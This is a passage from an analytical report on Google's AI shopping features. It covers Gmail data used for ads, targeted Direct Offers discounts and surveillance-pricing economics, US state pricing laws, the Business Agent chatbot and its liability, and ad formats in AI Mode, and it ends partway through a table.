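The critics question whether people knowingly agreed to let Google use their data for ads. Sood points out that people may be happy for Google to use an email to answer their question but not to choose their ads. Shah doubts that most people would have accepted the ad clause if Google had asked them. Ghedin calls the wording vague, "probably on purpose", and argues that Google pushes its AI features so hard that people can easily share something without noticing.

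The objection is strongest for people who connected Gmail between January and October, when Google's policy still contained the old promise without the exception. The new terms now apply to them too. Google had told the trade press in March that ads would probably come, but that is a poor substitute for asking users. Before the change, Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had complained that it took a journalist's question to find out how email might be linked to ads.

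People who connect now can at least read the exception first, but Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* doesn't make it easy to find. Near the top, Google states that personal data in Photos "is never used for ads". The "unless" comes further down, under the heading "Never used for Ads". A general note near the top warns that other services may have different policies, but a person who reads only the first few lines will wrongly conclude that there is no exception.

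Asking users a separate yes-or-no question about ads when they connect their email would mostly settle whether they agree to its influencing ads. Without that question, opting in is good evidence that someone wants a better assistant, but only weak evidence that they want their email to influence ads. The law may not require a separate question. In Taiwan, for example, a business that uses personal data for marketing must stop when the person objects, but the anoni.net community did not check how the rule would apply here. As of 1 November, the community had found no public response to the change from any data protection authority.

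### What the retailer learns

If a shopper only sees an offer, the rug shop probably learns very little about them. According to Sood, Google says it doesn't give advertisers identifying details such as a name or email address without permission. Google hasn't described its reports on Direct Offers, but if they resemble ordinary ad reports, the shop sees how often the offer appeared and how many clicks and sales followed.

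Once the shopper redeems the offer, the shop has their name, address and order. If the order includes a promo code that the shop uses only for Direct Offers, the shop can also record that the buyer was in AI Mode and that Google's software classed them as a likely customer. If the shop used AI Brief to aim the offer at people who have just moved house, it could guess that the buyer has just moved, even though Google never shared that. These are inferences from how the format works. The shop still wouldn't know about the $350 budget or the curled corners unless the shopper also told the shop's chatbot.

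## Whether targeted discounts raise prices for others

The first public dispute over Google's shopping tools was about prices. Lindsay Owens, who runs the economics think tank Groundwork Collaborative, called the new system "an NSA for capitalism" in a series of posts on X on 11 and 12 January 2026. Owens warned that Google could merge search history, AI conversations and retailers' data into the "ultimate surveillance pricing squeeze", according to PPC Land. Surveillance pricing means using personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing.

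### Upselling, overcharging and Google's reply

Owens mainly cited Google's plans for "personalized upselling", and described this as "analyzing your chat data and using it to overcharge you". Search Engine Journal's *Google: AI Mode Checkout Can't Raise Prices* traced this to the published plans for the Universal Commerce Protocol. The protocol's *Roadmap* lists "Native cross-sell and upsell modules" among its upcoming priorities and describes them as capabilities "for businesses to provide personalized recommendations and upsells based on user context." According to a note on the same page, the plans are not a commitment.

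A rug shop upsells when it steers someone from a $300 rug to a $450 one. The roadmap entry doesn't mention changing the price of either rug, so it is weak evidence of overcharging. Search Engine Journal points out that Google's technical write-up on UCP also lists "dynamic pricing" among the things AI shopping needs. That term usually refers to prices that change with demand or stock, which need not involve personal data. Owens had a stronger argument about the cost to the shopper. Someone who mentions a generous budget and ends up with the $450 rug has spent $150 more, even though neither price changed.

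Senator Elizabeth Warren reposted the thread and accused Google of helping retailers "trick you into spending more money". Google replied from its News from Google account on 12 January (PPC Land gives the 13th). It wrote that upselling is a standard way to show people premium options and that the choice stays with the user. It said merchants can use Direct Offers to lower a price or add extras such as free shipping, but that the format "cannot be used to raise prices". According to Search Engine Journal, Google also said that a shop may not list a product on Google for more than it charges on its own site. Merchant Center has long had policies to stop shops from advertising one price and charging a higher one at checkout.

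On 3 February Warren (2026) sent twelve questions to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Warren asked how retailers would decide when to offer "special discounts", whether people would see prices based on their own data, and whether Google's rule obliges retailers to charge the same on their own sites as on Google. Warren also raised the possibility that retailers' AI agents, each programmed to maximise profit, could push prices up together without an explicit agreement, but offered no evidence that this had happened.

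In her letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren overstates what Google said about upselling. She writes that Google "has admitted" it will use sensitive data for upselling and cites the post on X, but in the published quotations from that post, Google only explains what upselling means. A press release from her office, *Warren Sounds the Alarm on Google's New AI Shopping Partnerships* (2026), repeated the claim the next day. Warren asked for answers by 17 February. Google does not appear to have published any, and no later letter from Warren on the subject seems to be public.

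None of the twelve questions is about what happens to shoppers who get no offer, and Google's reply doesn't cover them either. Google's rule compares a shop's price on Google with the price on the shop's own site, so a shop that raises both on the same day still complies.

### A lamp and a kettle

Price discrimination means charging people different prices for the same product for reasons other than cost. Direct Offers does this through discounts. Srinivasan's promise that other shoppers' prices stay the same is true when an offer goes out. But a shop that knows it can discount selectively may set a different list price in the first place.

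Suppose a shop sells a lamp that costs it $40. Of ten shoppers, six would pay up to $100 and four would pay up to $80. If the shop has to charge everyone the same, its most profitable price is $80, because it sells ten lamps at a profit of $40 each. With targeted discounts, it can set a list price of $100 and offer $80 only to the four people who would otherwise not buy.

The shop also sells a kettle with the same unit cost. This time eight shoppers would pay $100 and two would pay $80.

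| | Lamp | Kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay $100 / $80 | 6 / 4 | 8 / 2 |
| Profit if everyone pays $80 | $400 | $400 |
| Profit if everyone is charged $100 | $360 | $480 |
| Best single price | $80 | $100 |
| Profit with a $100 list price and targeted $80 offers | $520 | $560 |
| Effect on those who would pay $100 | They pay $20 more | None |

For the lamp, targeting raises the list price from $80 to $100. The same ten people buy it, and the shop's extra $120 comes entirely from the six who now pay $20 more. For the kettle, the list price is $100 with or without targeting. With targeting, the shop sells two more kettles and earns $80 more, and nobody loses. But the two new buyers gain very little, because they pay exactly what the kettle is worth to them. They would gain more at a price of, say, $70.

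The shop follows Google's price rule in both cases, because the lamp costs $100 on its site and on Google, and the only other price shown on Google is lower. The shop raised the list price in its own system, not through Direct Offers, but it did so because Direct Offers had made the increase profitable. Google's reply is therefore accurate about each offer, but the six people who buy the lamp at full price still pay more as a result of Direct Offers.

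Whether a product behaves like the lamp or the kettle depends on how many shoppers would pay the higher price. Call their share *h*, the higher price *H*, the lower price *L* and the unit cost *c*. A single high price is already the best choice when

*h* × (*H* − *c*) > *L* − *c*

With the numbers above, that means *h* must be more than two thirds. Seven out of ten is enough, so with one more shopper willing to pay $100, the lamp would have had the same result as the kettle. The threshold would rise to 75% if the lamp cost the shop only $20 and fall to 50% if it cost $60, so targeted discounts are more likely to push up list prices on products with high margins. Cosmetics often have high margins, and both e.l.f. and L'Oréal are in the pilot, but that alone is not evidence that either company has changed its prices.

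This assumes that Google's software can find the right four people, though it can make some mistakes. Each needless discount to someone who would have paid $100 costs the lamp shop $20, and each $80 shopper the software misses costs it $40 in profit. The higher list price is still more profitable as long as these mistakes cost less than $120 in total. If the software wrongly discounts two of the six and misses one of the four, the shop earns $440, still more than $400, but the missed shopper now goes without a lamp.

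Direct Offers also misses people who never open AI Mode, which is the best reason to doubt that it has moved many list prices so far. If the offers reach only one of the four $80 shoppers, the lamp shop earns $400, the same as with a single price. A US pilot inside one part of Google Search probably doesn't reach a quarter of any large retailer's hesitant customers. But retailers also send targeted discounts by email and through their apps, and Direct Offers adds to the total they will consider when setting list prices.

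Hal Varian, who later became Google's chief economist, showed in *Price Discrimination and Social Welfare* (1985) that price discrimination of this kind can raise society's total welfare only if it increases the quantity sold. The kettle example meets that condition, with ten sales instead of eight. The lamp example doesn't, and if the software misses some of the $80 shoppers, fewer people get a lamp than before.

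### When two shops target the same people

The lamp shop can easily raise its price because it has no rivals. Shoppers on Google can usually buy a similar product elsewhere, and AI Mode is designed to help them compare.

Suppose two shops sell similar coffee makers for $100, and each coffee maker costs the shop $40. Each shop has six loyal customers who won't buy from the other. Another eight people buy wherever it is cheaper and split evenly when the prices are the same, so each shop sells ten coffee makers and makes a profit of $600. Neither shop cuts its list price to $80, because even though it would win all eight switchers, its loyal customers would pay less too and its profit would fall to $560.

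Now suppose both shops can send the switchers a private $20 discount. If only one does, it earns $680 and its rival earns $360. If both do, each earns $520. Each shop is better off sending the discount whatever the other does, so both send it and each earns $80 less than before. The eight switchers save $20 each, and no one pays more.

In *Competitive Coupon Targeting* (1995), Greg Shaffer and John Zhang found the same problem using a fuller model. When rival firms can aim coupons at people willing to switch brands, they end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm's best move leaves them all worse off. The firms lose the cost of distributing the coupons plus the discounts they give away. On this account, Direct Offers could benefit shoppers at retailers' expense.

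Whether targeted discounts raise prices for other customers depends on whom the shops target. In *Third-Degree Price Discrimination in Oligopoly* (1998), Kenneth Corts showed that targeting can lower every price when each firm's best customers are the ones its rival most wants to win over. If both firms think the same customers need a discount, the others can end up paying more.

Google says its software looks for purchase intent, and it has not mentioned brand loyalty. The software would probably judge a shopper the same way for two rug shops in the same conversation, which is closer to the bad case. "Market context" might make the outcome better, if it means that the software responds to a rival's lower price. Neither paper covers a market where one company's software decides for both shops, as it does in AI Mode. The firms in Shaffer and Zhang's paper each decide where to send their own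 coupons. If Google's software shows only one discount at a time, the shops may never enter the bidding war that helps the switchers.

### Evidence from real customers

The best field evidence on personalized prices comes from Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra's *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). Dubé and Misra worked with ZipRecruiter, a job site that at the time charged small employers $99 a month to advertise vacancies. In the first experiment, the company quoted nearly 8,000 prospective customers a random price, one of ten between $19 and $399. Dubé and Misra used the results to train a model that predicted each employer's response to a price from what the employer had entered when signing up. They then tested the model's personalized prices on a new group of customers.

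The best single price would have raised ZipRecruiter's profit by 55% compared with the $99 price. Personal prices would have raised profit 19% above that level, for a total gain of 86%. More than 60% of customers would have been better off with personal prices than with the best single price, but customers as a group would have lost, because the minority who paid more would have lost more than the majority gained. In simulations, giving the seller more detailed data sometimes helped customers and sometimes hurt them.

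The results partly support both sides of the January dispute. Owens was right that a seller who knows more about its customers can take more from them overall. Google's defenders can point out that most customers, those least willing to pay, got a better deal than they would have at the best single price. But that price was well above $99, and an employer used to paying $99 would hardly have seen a personal price of $200 as a discount.

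ZipRecruiter could quote each of its business customers any price. With Direct Offers, a shop can only discount from its list price, but if it sets that price high enough, it can still produce almost any pattern of personal prices. The pilot began with simple deals such as 20% off, which are far less tailored than a price for each customer. Deals that Gemini assembles for a specific search are a step toward that kind of pricing.

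Neither Google nor any pilot retailer has published figures on list prices before and after retailers joined. Google could fairly easily check whether list prices rose faster at participating shops than at similar shops that stayed out, because it receives both groups' prices in their product feeds. A difference would not prove that Direct Offers caused the rise, since shops that join a discount pilot may already have been planning to change their prices, but finding no difference would be some evidence that the program does not raise list prices.

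### Shoppers who learn to hesitate

Shoppers learn how to get discounts. Many already know to leave a full online basket overnight and wait for an email with 10% off. In AI Mode, a shopper could try something similar by writing "that's more than I wanted to spend" about a lamp they would gladly buy for $100.

Every $100 shopper who gets the discount this way costs the shop $20. The kettle shop earns $560 when nobody pretends, but if more than four of its eight $100 shoppers do, it earns less than the $480 it would get by charging everyone $100, and it should stop making offers. The lamp shop can tolerate much more pretending. Even if all six of its $100 shoppers learn the trick, it earns $400, the same as with a single price of $80. So gaming tends to end targeted discounts that do no harm, but not those that have raised the list price. Meanwhile, people who don't know the trick or don't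 like haggling pay the full price.

Alessandro Acquisti and Varian studied a related problem in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (2005). In their simplest model, customers know that what they do now affects the price they see later, and the seller can commit to a pricing policy. The seller then gains nothing by basing prices on past behaviour, because customers who would pay more hold off buying to get the lower price. Such pricing can be profitable if some customers don't look ahead, or if the seller can offer returning customers a better service.

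It isn't clear whether hesitating helps shoppers get a discount in AI Mode. Google describes the audience for Direct Offers as people who are "ready to buy", and someone who sounds doubtful may look less ready. But someone who needs a rug by Friday is very ready to buy and also quite likely to pay full price. Giving discounts mainly to people like that would waste the retailers' money, and the lamp shop would have no reason to raise its list price. Shoppers can only guess which signals count, so their safest tactic is probably not to reveal their maximum budget.

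### Which laws reach a discount

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a study of surveillance pricing in July 2024. It ordered eight companies that supply or advise on pricing tools, including Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, Accenture and McKinsey, to hand over information. Google was not among them. In January 2025, FTC staff published initial findings that the tools could draw on a person's location, browsing, mouse movements and abandoned baskets, and that the suppliers had at least 250 clients between them. The study covered personalised discounts as well as prices. But because staff relied on hypothetical examples, the findings don't show how often shops personalise prices or discounts, or how this affects list prices. The study is also not legally binding. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) notes that the states have taken the lead since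 the change of administration.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) compares the three state laws enacted this year. The table below adds New York's 2025 law and the bill that would replace it. Here, a "private discount" means a discount a shop gives to selected people based on their data, as in Direct Offers.

| Law | What it covers | Start | Private discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
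| New York, disclosure law of 2025 | Most goods and services | In force | Arguably need a label |
| Maryland | Untaxed food from large food shops and delivery services | 1 October 2026 | Allowed |
| Connecticut | Retail goods in general | 1 February 2027 | Allowed if the seller posts the terms |
| New Jersey | Groceries, including household, beauty and pet products | 1 August 2027 | Banned unless anyone eligible can get them on public terms |
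| New York, One Fair Price Act | Most goods and services | Not yet signed | Probably banned in the form Google describes |

Maryland's lawmakers took much the same view as Google, that the danger lies in charging an individual more. Their law bans using personal data to set higher prices, but not to offer promotions. Even if it covered lamps as well as food, it wouldn't help the six lamp buyers, since they pay the same list price as anyone else without an offer. One clause could still affect discounts, because it bars shops from using data on protected characteristics, such as race, in a way that withholds an advantage from someone.

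Connecticut exempts discounts meant to win, keep or win back a customer, provided that the seller "prominently posts" the discount and its terms. Direct Offers easily qualifies if the seller only has to show these to the person who gets the offer. If the seller has to show them to everyone, the offer is no longer private. For price increases, Connecticut requires a label that reads "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA."

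New Jersey's law defines groceries to include health and beauty products, pet food and pet supplies, so it may be relevant to Petco, Chewy, e.l.f. and L'Oréal, which are in the Direct Offers pilot. The ban applies whether the personalized price is higher or lower, and customers can sue for three times their loss. It isn't clear how a court would calculate the loss of someone who paid the list price and never saw the discount.

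A 2025 New York law requires a label on personalised prices: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) reports that each violation can cost up to $1,000 and that the law survived a free-speech challenge from the National Retail Federation. The law may well apply to a rug shop that charges some shoppers $300 and others $240, because Google's algorithm determines which price each shopper gets, though the shop could argue that a person set both prices and the algorithm only chose the audience. The law also exempts one specific kind of lower price, for existing subscribers, an exemption that would be largely unnecessary if the law didn't cover lower prices in general. Google has announced only the label "Sponsored deal", which doesn't disclose that shoppers' data played a part.

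### New York's One Fair Price Act

On 4 June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill that would replace the label with a ban. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), defines surveillance pricing as pricing set wholly or partly by an algorithm that uses personal data to offer customers different prices for the same goods. Personal data includes anything a company could reasonably link to a person or device, which would usually include a conversation in AI Mode.

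The bill exempts several kinds of discount, including loyalty schemes open to all on public terms, discounts for people who identify themselves as members of a group such as veterans or teachers, and discounts based only on a customer's past purchases from that shop. None of these covers a discount that depends on what someone has just typed into a search engine. The shop would also have to give an exempt discount to every customer who meets its published conditions, and Google has published no conditions for purchase intent.

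The bill does let businesses market a generally available discount to attract a new customer. If anyone could get 20% off the rug, Google could still advertise the deal only to likely buyers. The format would then work like an ordinary ad for a sale, and the shop could no longer charge some people $300 and others $240.

The Business Council of New York State, a lobby group for employers, says the bill would deprive New Yorkers of discounts. Its leaflet, *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026), gives the example of a shopper who looks at a winter coat, leaves without buying it and later gets 10% off. Of the familiar kinds of discount, this is the most like a Direct Offer, and the council sees "no plausible safe harbor" for it. The leaflet is about an earlier version of the bill, and lawmakers have since addressed some of its complaints, for example by allowing birthday discounts and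 discounts that apply automatically. They did not add browsing data to the exemptions, so the council is probably still right about the coat discount.

Supporters of the bill dispute the general charge. State Senate leader Andrea Stewart-Cousins said lawmakers were not trying to capture "loyalty programs and legitimate discounts", according to BTPM (2026). Clark (2026) reports in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* that the office of Attorney General Letitia James, which helped write the bill, also rejects the council's reading. Consumer Reports' *Memorandum in Support of A9349B and S8623B* (2026) supports the ban for a narrower reason, to stop companies from using search history or guesses about income to set prices by what each person is willing and able to pay.

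The council agrees that nobody should pay more than "the standard price" because of their data. Like Google's reply to Owens, this assumes that the standard price is fixed. The kettle's standard price is fixed, so under a ban the shop would lose two sales and two people would go without a kettle. For the lamp, a ban would bring the standard price back down to $80. Lawmakers can't tell in advance which products are like the kettle and which are like the lamp, so a general ban will prevent some sales and lower some standard prices.

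Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to decide whether to sign New York's ban on surveillance pricing (PYMNTS, *New York Governor Weighs Signing Ban on Surveillance Pricing*). The Business Council began a six-figure campaign against the bill in November and was still urging a veto on 1 December (Bolt, 2026, *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*). The New York City Council has approved its own ban, making the city the second in the country with one (Berthiaume, 2026, *New York City bans surveillance pricing*). In California, a similar bill passed both houses but missed its final vote on 31 August (Gizmodo, *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*).

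If Hochul signs, the ban takes effect 180 days later, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. The rug shop would be the obvious target because it is the seller. Google's software picks the shoppers, but the bill exempts a service provider acting for another business unless it recklessly disregards that business's violations. Google might therefore avoid a penalty for choices its software made, even if the shop is fined for them.

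## How a Business Agent answers shoppers

Shoppers open Business Agent by clicking "Ask" on a shop's brand profile. The shop chooses the greeting and colours, but Google's Gemini model writes the answers, so an answer can appear under the shop's name without anyone there having read it.

### From sales assistant to Business Agent

Google had tested this kind of chat for more than a year before the launch. In November 2024, Search Engine Roundtable reported a test called "Get help from Google's sales assistant". Brodie Clark, a search specialist, had found it behind a "Shop" button under the organic result for a brand. The chat suggested products from the shop's free listings, and it was unclear whether shops had to opt in. By February 2025, the assistant also appeared in brand panels, the boxes about a company on the results page. In August, Google tested a chat button in place of the shop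 button.

Google's own account starts only with the 2025 chat feature on brand profiles, from which Business Agent developed.

### Setting it up

At launch, according to Search Engine Roundtable, a retailer could customise the agent only if it was in the US and had a verified Merchant Center account, a claimed brand profile and at least 50 approved offers. An "offer" here is a product listing, not a discount, so a pottery that sells 30 kinds of bowl would not qualify, however many bowls it sells.

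Until a retailer customises the agent, Google shows shoppers a standard version with Google's branding. Shoppers may therefore already be asking the agent about a shop whose owner has never opened the settings.

Retailers can customise the agent in Merchant Center, through the Google & YouTube app on Shopify, or in Google Search itself by looking up their exact business name. The Shopify app is the quickest, because it imports the logo, colours and support contact automatically. On its help page, Google lists these settings:

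- The tone of voice. Google copies the tone of the shop's website if it detects one, or the retailer can choose Google's own neutral tone.
- The welcome message.
- Conversation starters, which are suggested questions that a shopper can click.
- The header and background colours.
- A support contact, so that shoppers can reach a person.

None of these settings changes the information the agent uses to answer shoppers. A shop that finds a wrong answer can click "thumbs down" in the chat, as anyone can. Otherwise, it has to fix its website or product data and wait for Gemini to pick up the change. Google explains how to turn off the customised branding, but not how to remove the chat.

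### What Gemini works from

Gemini draws on the retailer's Merchant Center account and website. Google's three sample questions differ a lot in difficulty. The first, what a rug is made of, only requires Gemini to look up the material. The second, whether a pair of shoes runs true to size, is harder because the best evidence comes from people who have worn them, and the retailer's website may offer only a size chart or the retailer's own assurance. The third, about tiles, requires arithmetic.

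The new product attributes should help with all three. Google had promised "dozens" of them in January. In May it opened what it calls conversational attributes to retailers worldwide, and Search Engine Roundtable listed six:

- **Question and answer** holds up to 30 pairs per product.
- **Document link** points to PDF files such as user guides and assembly instructions, which Google uses to answer detailed questions, according to Google's *Document link [document_link]*.
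- **Related product** tells Google how two products are connected, for instance that one is a substitute for the other.
- **Item group title** gives one name to a product that comes in several versions.
- **Variant option** identifies the version. In Google's *Item group title [item_group_title]*, a shoe called "Low Top Shoes" has a variant with a mid heel in size 8 wide, although the same sample's title calls it "8 Narrow".
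- **Popularity rank** shows how well a product sells compared with the shop's other products.

All six are optional, and leaving them out doesn't affect whether Google approves a product, as Mergado's *Conversational Attributes in Google Shopping Feeds* notes.

The question-and-answer attribute has the most obvious use in a chat. Google's *Question and answer [question_and_answer]* allows 1,000 characters for each question and each answer, but only 10,000 for all of a product's pairs combined. A shop that uses all 30 pairs therefore has about 333 characters per pair. Retailers may not put prices or dates in the pairs, because these become outdated and have their own attributes. If a linked PDF already has the information, Google wants retailers to leave out the pair, and it extracts the answer from the PDF.

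Google asks retailers for correct answers, but mistakes are easy to make. One of Google's own sample entries says a kettle has "five settings" and then lists four temperatures. A chatbot that repeated the entry word for word would give the shopper a wrong answer.

Popularity rank has a different weakness, because the retailer supplies it. Google's *Popularity rank [popularity_rank]* describes it as a way to tell shoppers about best sellers. A shop with too many unsold rugs has a reason to exaggerate their popularity, and Google can't easily check the ranking against sales it doesn't see.

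### Four boxes of tiles

Google's third sample question asks how many boxes of tiles a shopper needs for a 20-square-foot backsplash, the tiled strip of wall behind a kitchen counter. Google doesn't supply the answer. Suppose one box covers 5.5 square feet, and the shopper allows 10% extra for tiles that break or need cutting:

20 × 1.10 = 22 square feet

22 ÷ 5.5 = 4 boxes

The shopper would also need four boxes with no allowance for waste, because 20 ÷ 5.5 is about 3.6 and shops don't sell part of a box. With a 15% allowance, the shopper needs 23 square feet and has to buy a fifth box. A good answer would therefore mention the allowance, so that someone planning a difficult pattern can change it.

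If the feed doesn't include the area a box of tiles covers, Gemini may find it on the shop's website or work it out from other details. For example, a 3-by-6-inch tile covers an eighth of a square foot, so a box of 44 covers 5.5 square feet. If those details are missing too, the agent should tell the shopper it doesn't have the answer and give them the support contact.

Gemini may fill the gap with a plausible number. If it assumes 10 square feet per box, it will recommend three boxes. Three boxes cover only 16.5 square feet, which leaves 3.5 square feet of bare wall even if no tile breaks. The shopper may find out halfway through the job, and tiles from a second order can come from a different batch with a slightly different shade. If Gemini assumes 5 square feet instead, the shopper buys five boxes and has one left over. Either answer would look fine in the chat because the arithmetic is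 correct and only the assumed coverage is wrong.

Google has published no figures on how often the agent guesses. A retailer can easily reduce the risk by adding one question-and-answer pair that gives the coverage of a box, but then has to keep it up to date. If the manufacturer switches to boxes that cover 5 square feet and the retailer corrects only its website, Gemini will have two conflicting figures, and Google doesn't explain which source takes priority.

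### What has shipped since January

Google attached several promises to Business Agent in January, due "in the coming months". By late October 2026, most of them were still promises:

| January promise | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training on the retailer's own data | "Coming soon" |
| Customer insights | "Coming soon", now as performance insights |
| Offers for related products | Not mentioned on the help page |
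| Purchases inside the chat | "Coming soon" |
| Dozens of new product attributes | Six listed in May |

The "coming soon" list on Google's help page is probably still accurate, because Google has updated at least part of the page since launch. The page now includes the tone-of-voice setting, which was missing from the instructions that Search Engine Roundtable copied on launch day.

The missing training feature matters most for the quality of answers, because it would let a shop add size guides, brand guidelines and details of its services. For now, a shop can publish a size guide on its website or link a PDF to each product, which provides some of the same information but takes more work.

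A retailer could easily mistake AI Performance Insights for the promised insights. This separate Merchant Center report, launched in July, compares a brand's visibility in Google's AI results with that of similar brands. *Google Merchant Center AI Performance Insights Add AI Search Intent, Terms & Attribution* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that it gained data on search terms and intent in September. That data may help a rug shop see why people find it, but it doesn't replace knowing what they ask the shop's chatbot.

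The delay to purchases is harder to explain, since native checkout already works in AI Mode and the Gemini app, as Osmundson reports.

There is little evidence on results, and neither Google nor the launch retailers, such as Lowe's and Reebok, appears to have published figures on accuracy, sales or returns. *What Is Business Agent in Google Merchant Center?*, by Igniting Business, a marketing agency that has set up agents for clients, recommends trying the agent because it is free. That is reasonable advice, but it isn't evidence that the agent leads to sales. A retailer could learn more in an afternoon by asking its own agent 50 questions it knows the answers to, including a few that its website doesn't cover.

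### Whose adviser it is

A shopper who asks AI Mode for a washable rug gets products from many shops. If the shopper then opens the chat on one shop's profile, they are still in Google Search and a Gemini model still writes the replies, but the chatbot now works as that shop's sales associate. Shoppers can easily miss the change, especially in the standard version, where Google's branding suggests a neutral guide.

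The closest thing to an independent test of Business Agent took place in 2025, before it existed. A user named David Kyle tried a chatbot for Poshmark, which later became one of the launch retailers. According to Value Added Resource's *Poshmark Taps Into Google, Perplexity Partnerships To Boost Brand Visibility*, the chatbot could help only with Poshmark listings, even after Kyle told it that he didn't want to shop there. It also described itself as part of a direct collaboration between Poshmark and Google. This is one person's experience with an earlier tool, and Google may have changed the behaviour since. Still, a chatbot that "acts like a virtual associate" has the same job as a salesperson at Lowe's, who wouldn't be expected to recommend another store.

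The shop's logo on a Business Agent shows shoppers that the advice comes from a seller. Courtney Rose, Google's vice president for retail, told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that speaking in the brand's voice helps brands stand out and build a relationship with the customer. But the logo creates a smaller misunderstanding, because shoppers may assume that the shop wrote or at least checked the answers.

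According to Storyboard18, a Google spokesperson told TechCrunch during the January dispute over pricing that Business Agent can't change a retailer's prices based on an individual user's data. If so, two shoppers who ask about the same rug should get the same price. The statement doesn't cover which rug the agent recommends, so the promised offers for related products could still lead to the kind of upselling Owens criticised.

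### Who answers for a wrong answer

Anyone who uses the agent accepts Google's general terms of service and its rules on generative AI, so the shopper's agreement about the chat is with Google. If the shopper orders three boxes of tiles and runs short, though, the shop will probably get the complaint. Google's *Business Agent policy* (2026) warns that the chatbot may give inaccurate or offensive information, and that people shouldn't rely on it for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. Estimating how many boxes of tiles to buy isn't professional advice, so only the general warning about inaccurate information applies.

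Retailers accept separate terms for Business Agent, for instance when they publish it from Shopify. Google's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service*, which cover a different retail product, make a business "solely responsible" for supervising its AI agents and for everything they do. Such a clause would be harder to defend for Business Agent, because a retailer that controls only the greeting, tone and colours can't supervise much.

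The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It said a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

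The decision doesn't bind other courts, but some lawmakers have since adopted the same principle. Under Utah's AI law, in force since May 2024, a business can't defend itself against a consumer protection claim by blaming generative AI. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously.

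Warnings can still help a defendant. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, partly because OpenAI tells users that answers may be wrong. But that was a defamation case, and the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, unlike a shopper who buys too few tiles because of a chatbot's answer.

Business Agent is a harder case than Air Canada's chatbot because it runs on Google's site rather than the retailer's. The tile shop can say it supplied the right coverage figure if the figure was in the feed and Gemini didn't use it, but Google can blame the shop's data if the figure was missing. A court might well give weight to the name on the chat. In that case, adding its logo would be riskier for a retailer than keeping Google's standard version, even though the logo is fairer to shoppers.

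Few of these disputes will reach a court, because a box of tiles isn't worth suing over. The shop will usually send another box or accept a return to keep the customer, so it will pay for Gemini's mistake.

### Who gets to read the chat

Google stores shoppers' chats with a shop's Business Agent, despite assuring merchants that they keep their customer data. The insights it promised retailers had not arrived by late October, so a shop may not learn that a shopper told its agent about a $350 budget.

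Human reviewers may read some of the conversations to improve Business Agent, depending on the user's account settings. Google first separates these conversations from the user's account and uses automated tools to remove details such as email addresses and phone numbers. Google also warns people not to enter anything confidential, but shoppers may not expect to need that advice in a chat with a shop's logo. Someone choosing a mattress might describe a back injury, which is harder for software to remove than a phone number.

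Shoppers can delete their Business Agent activity by clearing their Google Search history. Doing so may not delete a copy that Google has already separated from the account for review, because Google would need a way to trace it back to the shopper.

Avery (2026) reports in *Google Merchant Center Terms of Service Update, June 2026* that new Merchant Center terms took effect on 15 June 2026 and allow Google to index retailers' marketing emails by default. Avery, who co-founded an ad agency, advises most brands that sell directly to consumers to opt out. The only sources Google lists for Business Agent are Merchant Center data, the business's website and other data the business provides, so it isn't clear that these emails would affect the agent's answers.

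### Business Agent for Leads

The unpaid agent mainly reaches people who already know the shop, since they have to search for it by name. Business Agent for Leads, the version inside an ad, lets an advertiser pay to reach people who have never heard of the business, possibly including the student comparing universities in Google's example.

In *Business Agent for Leads*, Google tells advertisers that this version will also collect details from potential customers at any hour and "filter prospects", so that sales staff deal only with people who meet the advertiser's criteria. The university's software is therefore gathering information about a student who thinks they are only asking about the university. If they mention weak grades or a tight budget, the chat may class them as a poor prospect before they have spoken to anyone. Google's pitch doesn't mention telling them the criteria.

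Google also promises advertisers that the answers come "without the risk of hallucination", meaning without statements the model has made up. It bases this promise on grounding, which ties the model's answers to the advertiser's website. Grounding does reduce made-up statements, but it is implausible that it removes the risk entirely, and Google itself warns shoppers in its policy for the unpaid agent that answers may be inaccurate. Grounding also can't correct errors on the website. If the university's site still has last year's fees on an old page, the chat can quote them accurately and mislead the student by thousands of dollars.

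Google may be planning something similar for local businesses. In July 2026, The 215 Guys, a marketing agency, described a new message inbox in Google Business Profile, the service behind business listings on Search and Maps. An AI agent in the inbox could answer customers' questions, and a "Promotion" tab seemed to let a business run ads that open a chat. The agency treated the inbox as unfinished, so the link to ads is only a guess based on what was visible.

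## How ads are chosen, placed and labelled in AI answers

Direct Offers is still at least partly a pilot, so most of the ads shoppers see in AI Mode are probably of other kinds, which have become common. In July, *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* (Southern, 2026) reported on an analysis that found text ads on nearly a third of commercial keywords. By November, a single answer could include four ads, according to *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* (Schwartz, 2026), although ordinary search results have had room for four since 2016.

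### The paid formats side by side

Search Engine Land's *Google tests new conversational ad formats in AI Mode and Search* (2026) reports that Google announced Conversational Discovery ads and Highlighted Answers in May 2026 and was testing both in the US. Several of the other formats became known mainly through screenshots posted by search specialists, so parts of this table are based on what people reported seeing.

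| Format | Where it sits | Who writes the words | What triggers it | Label |
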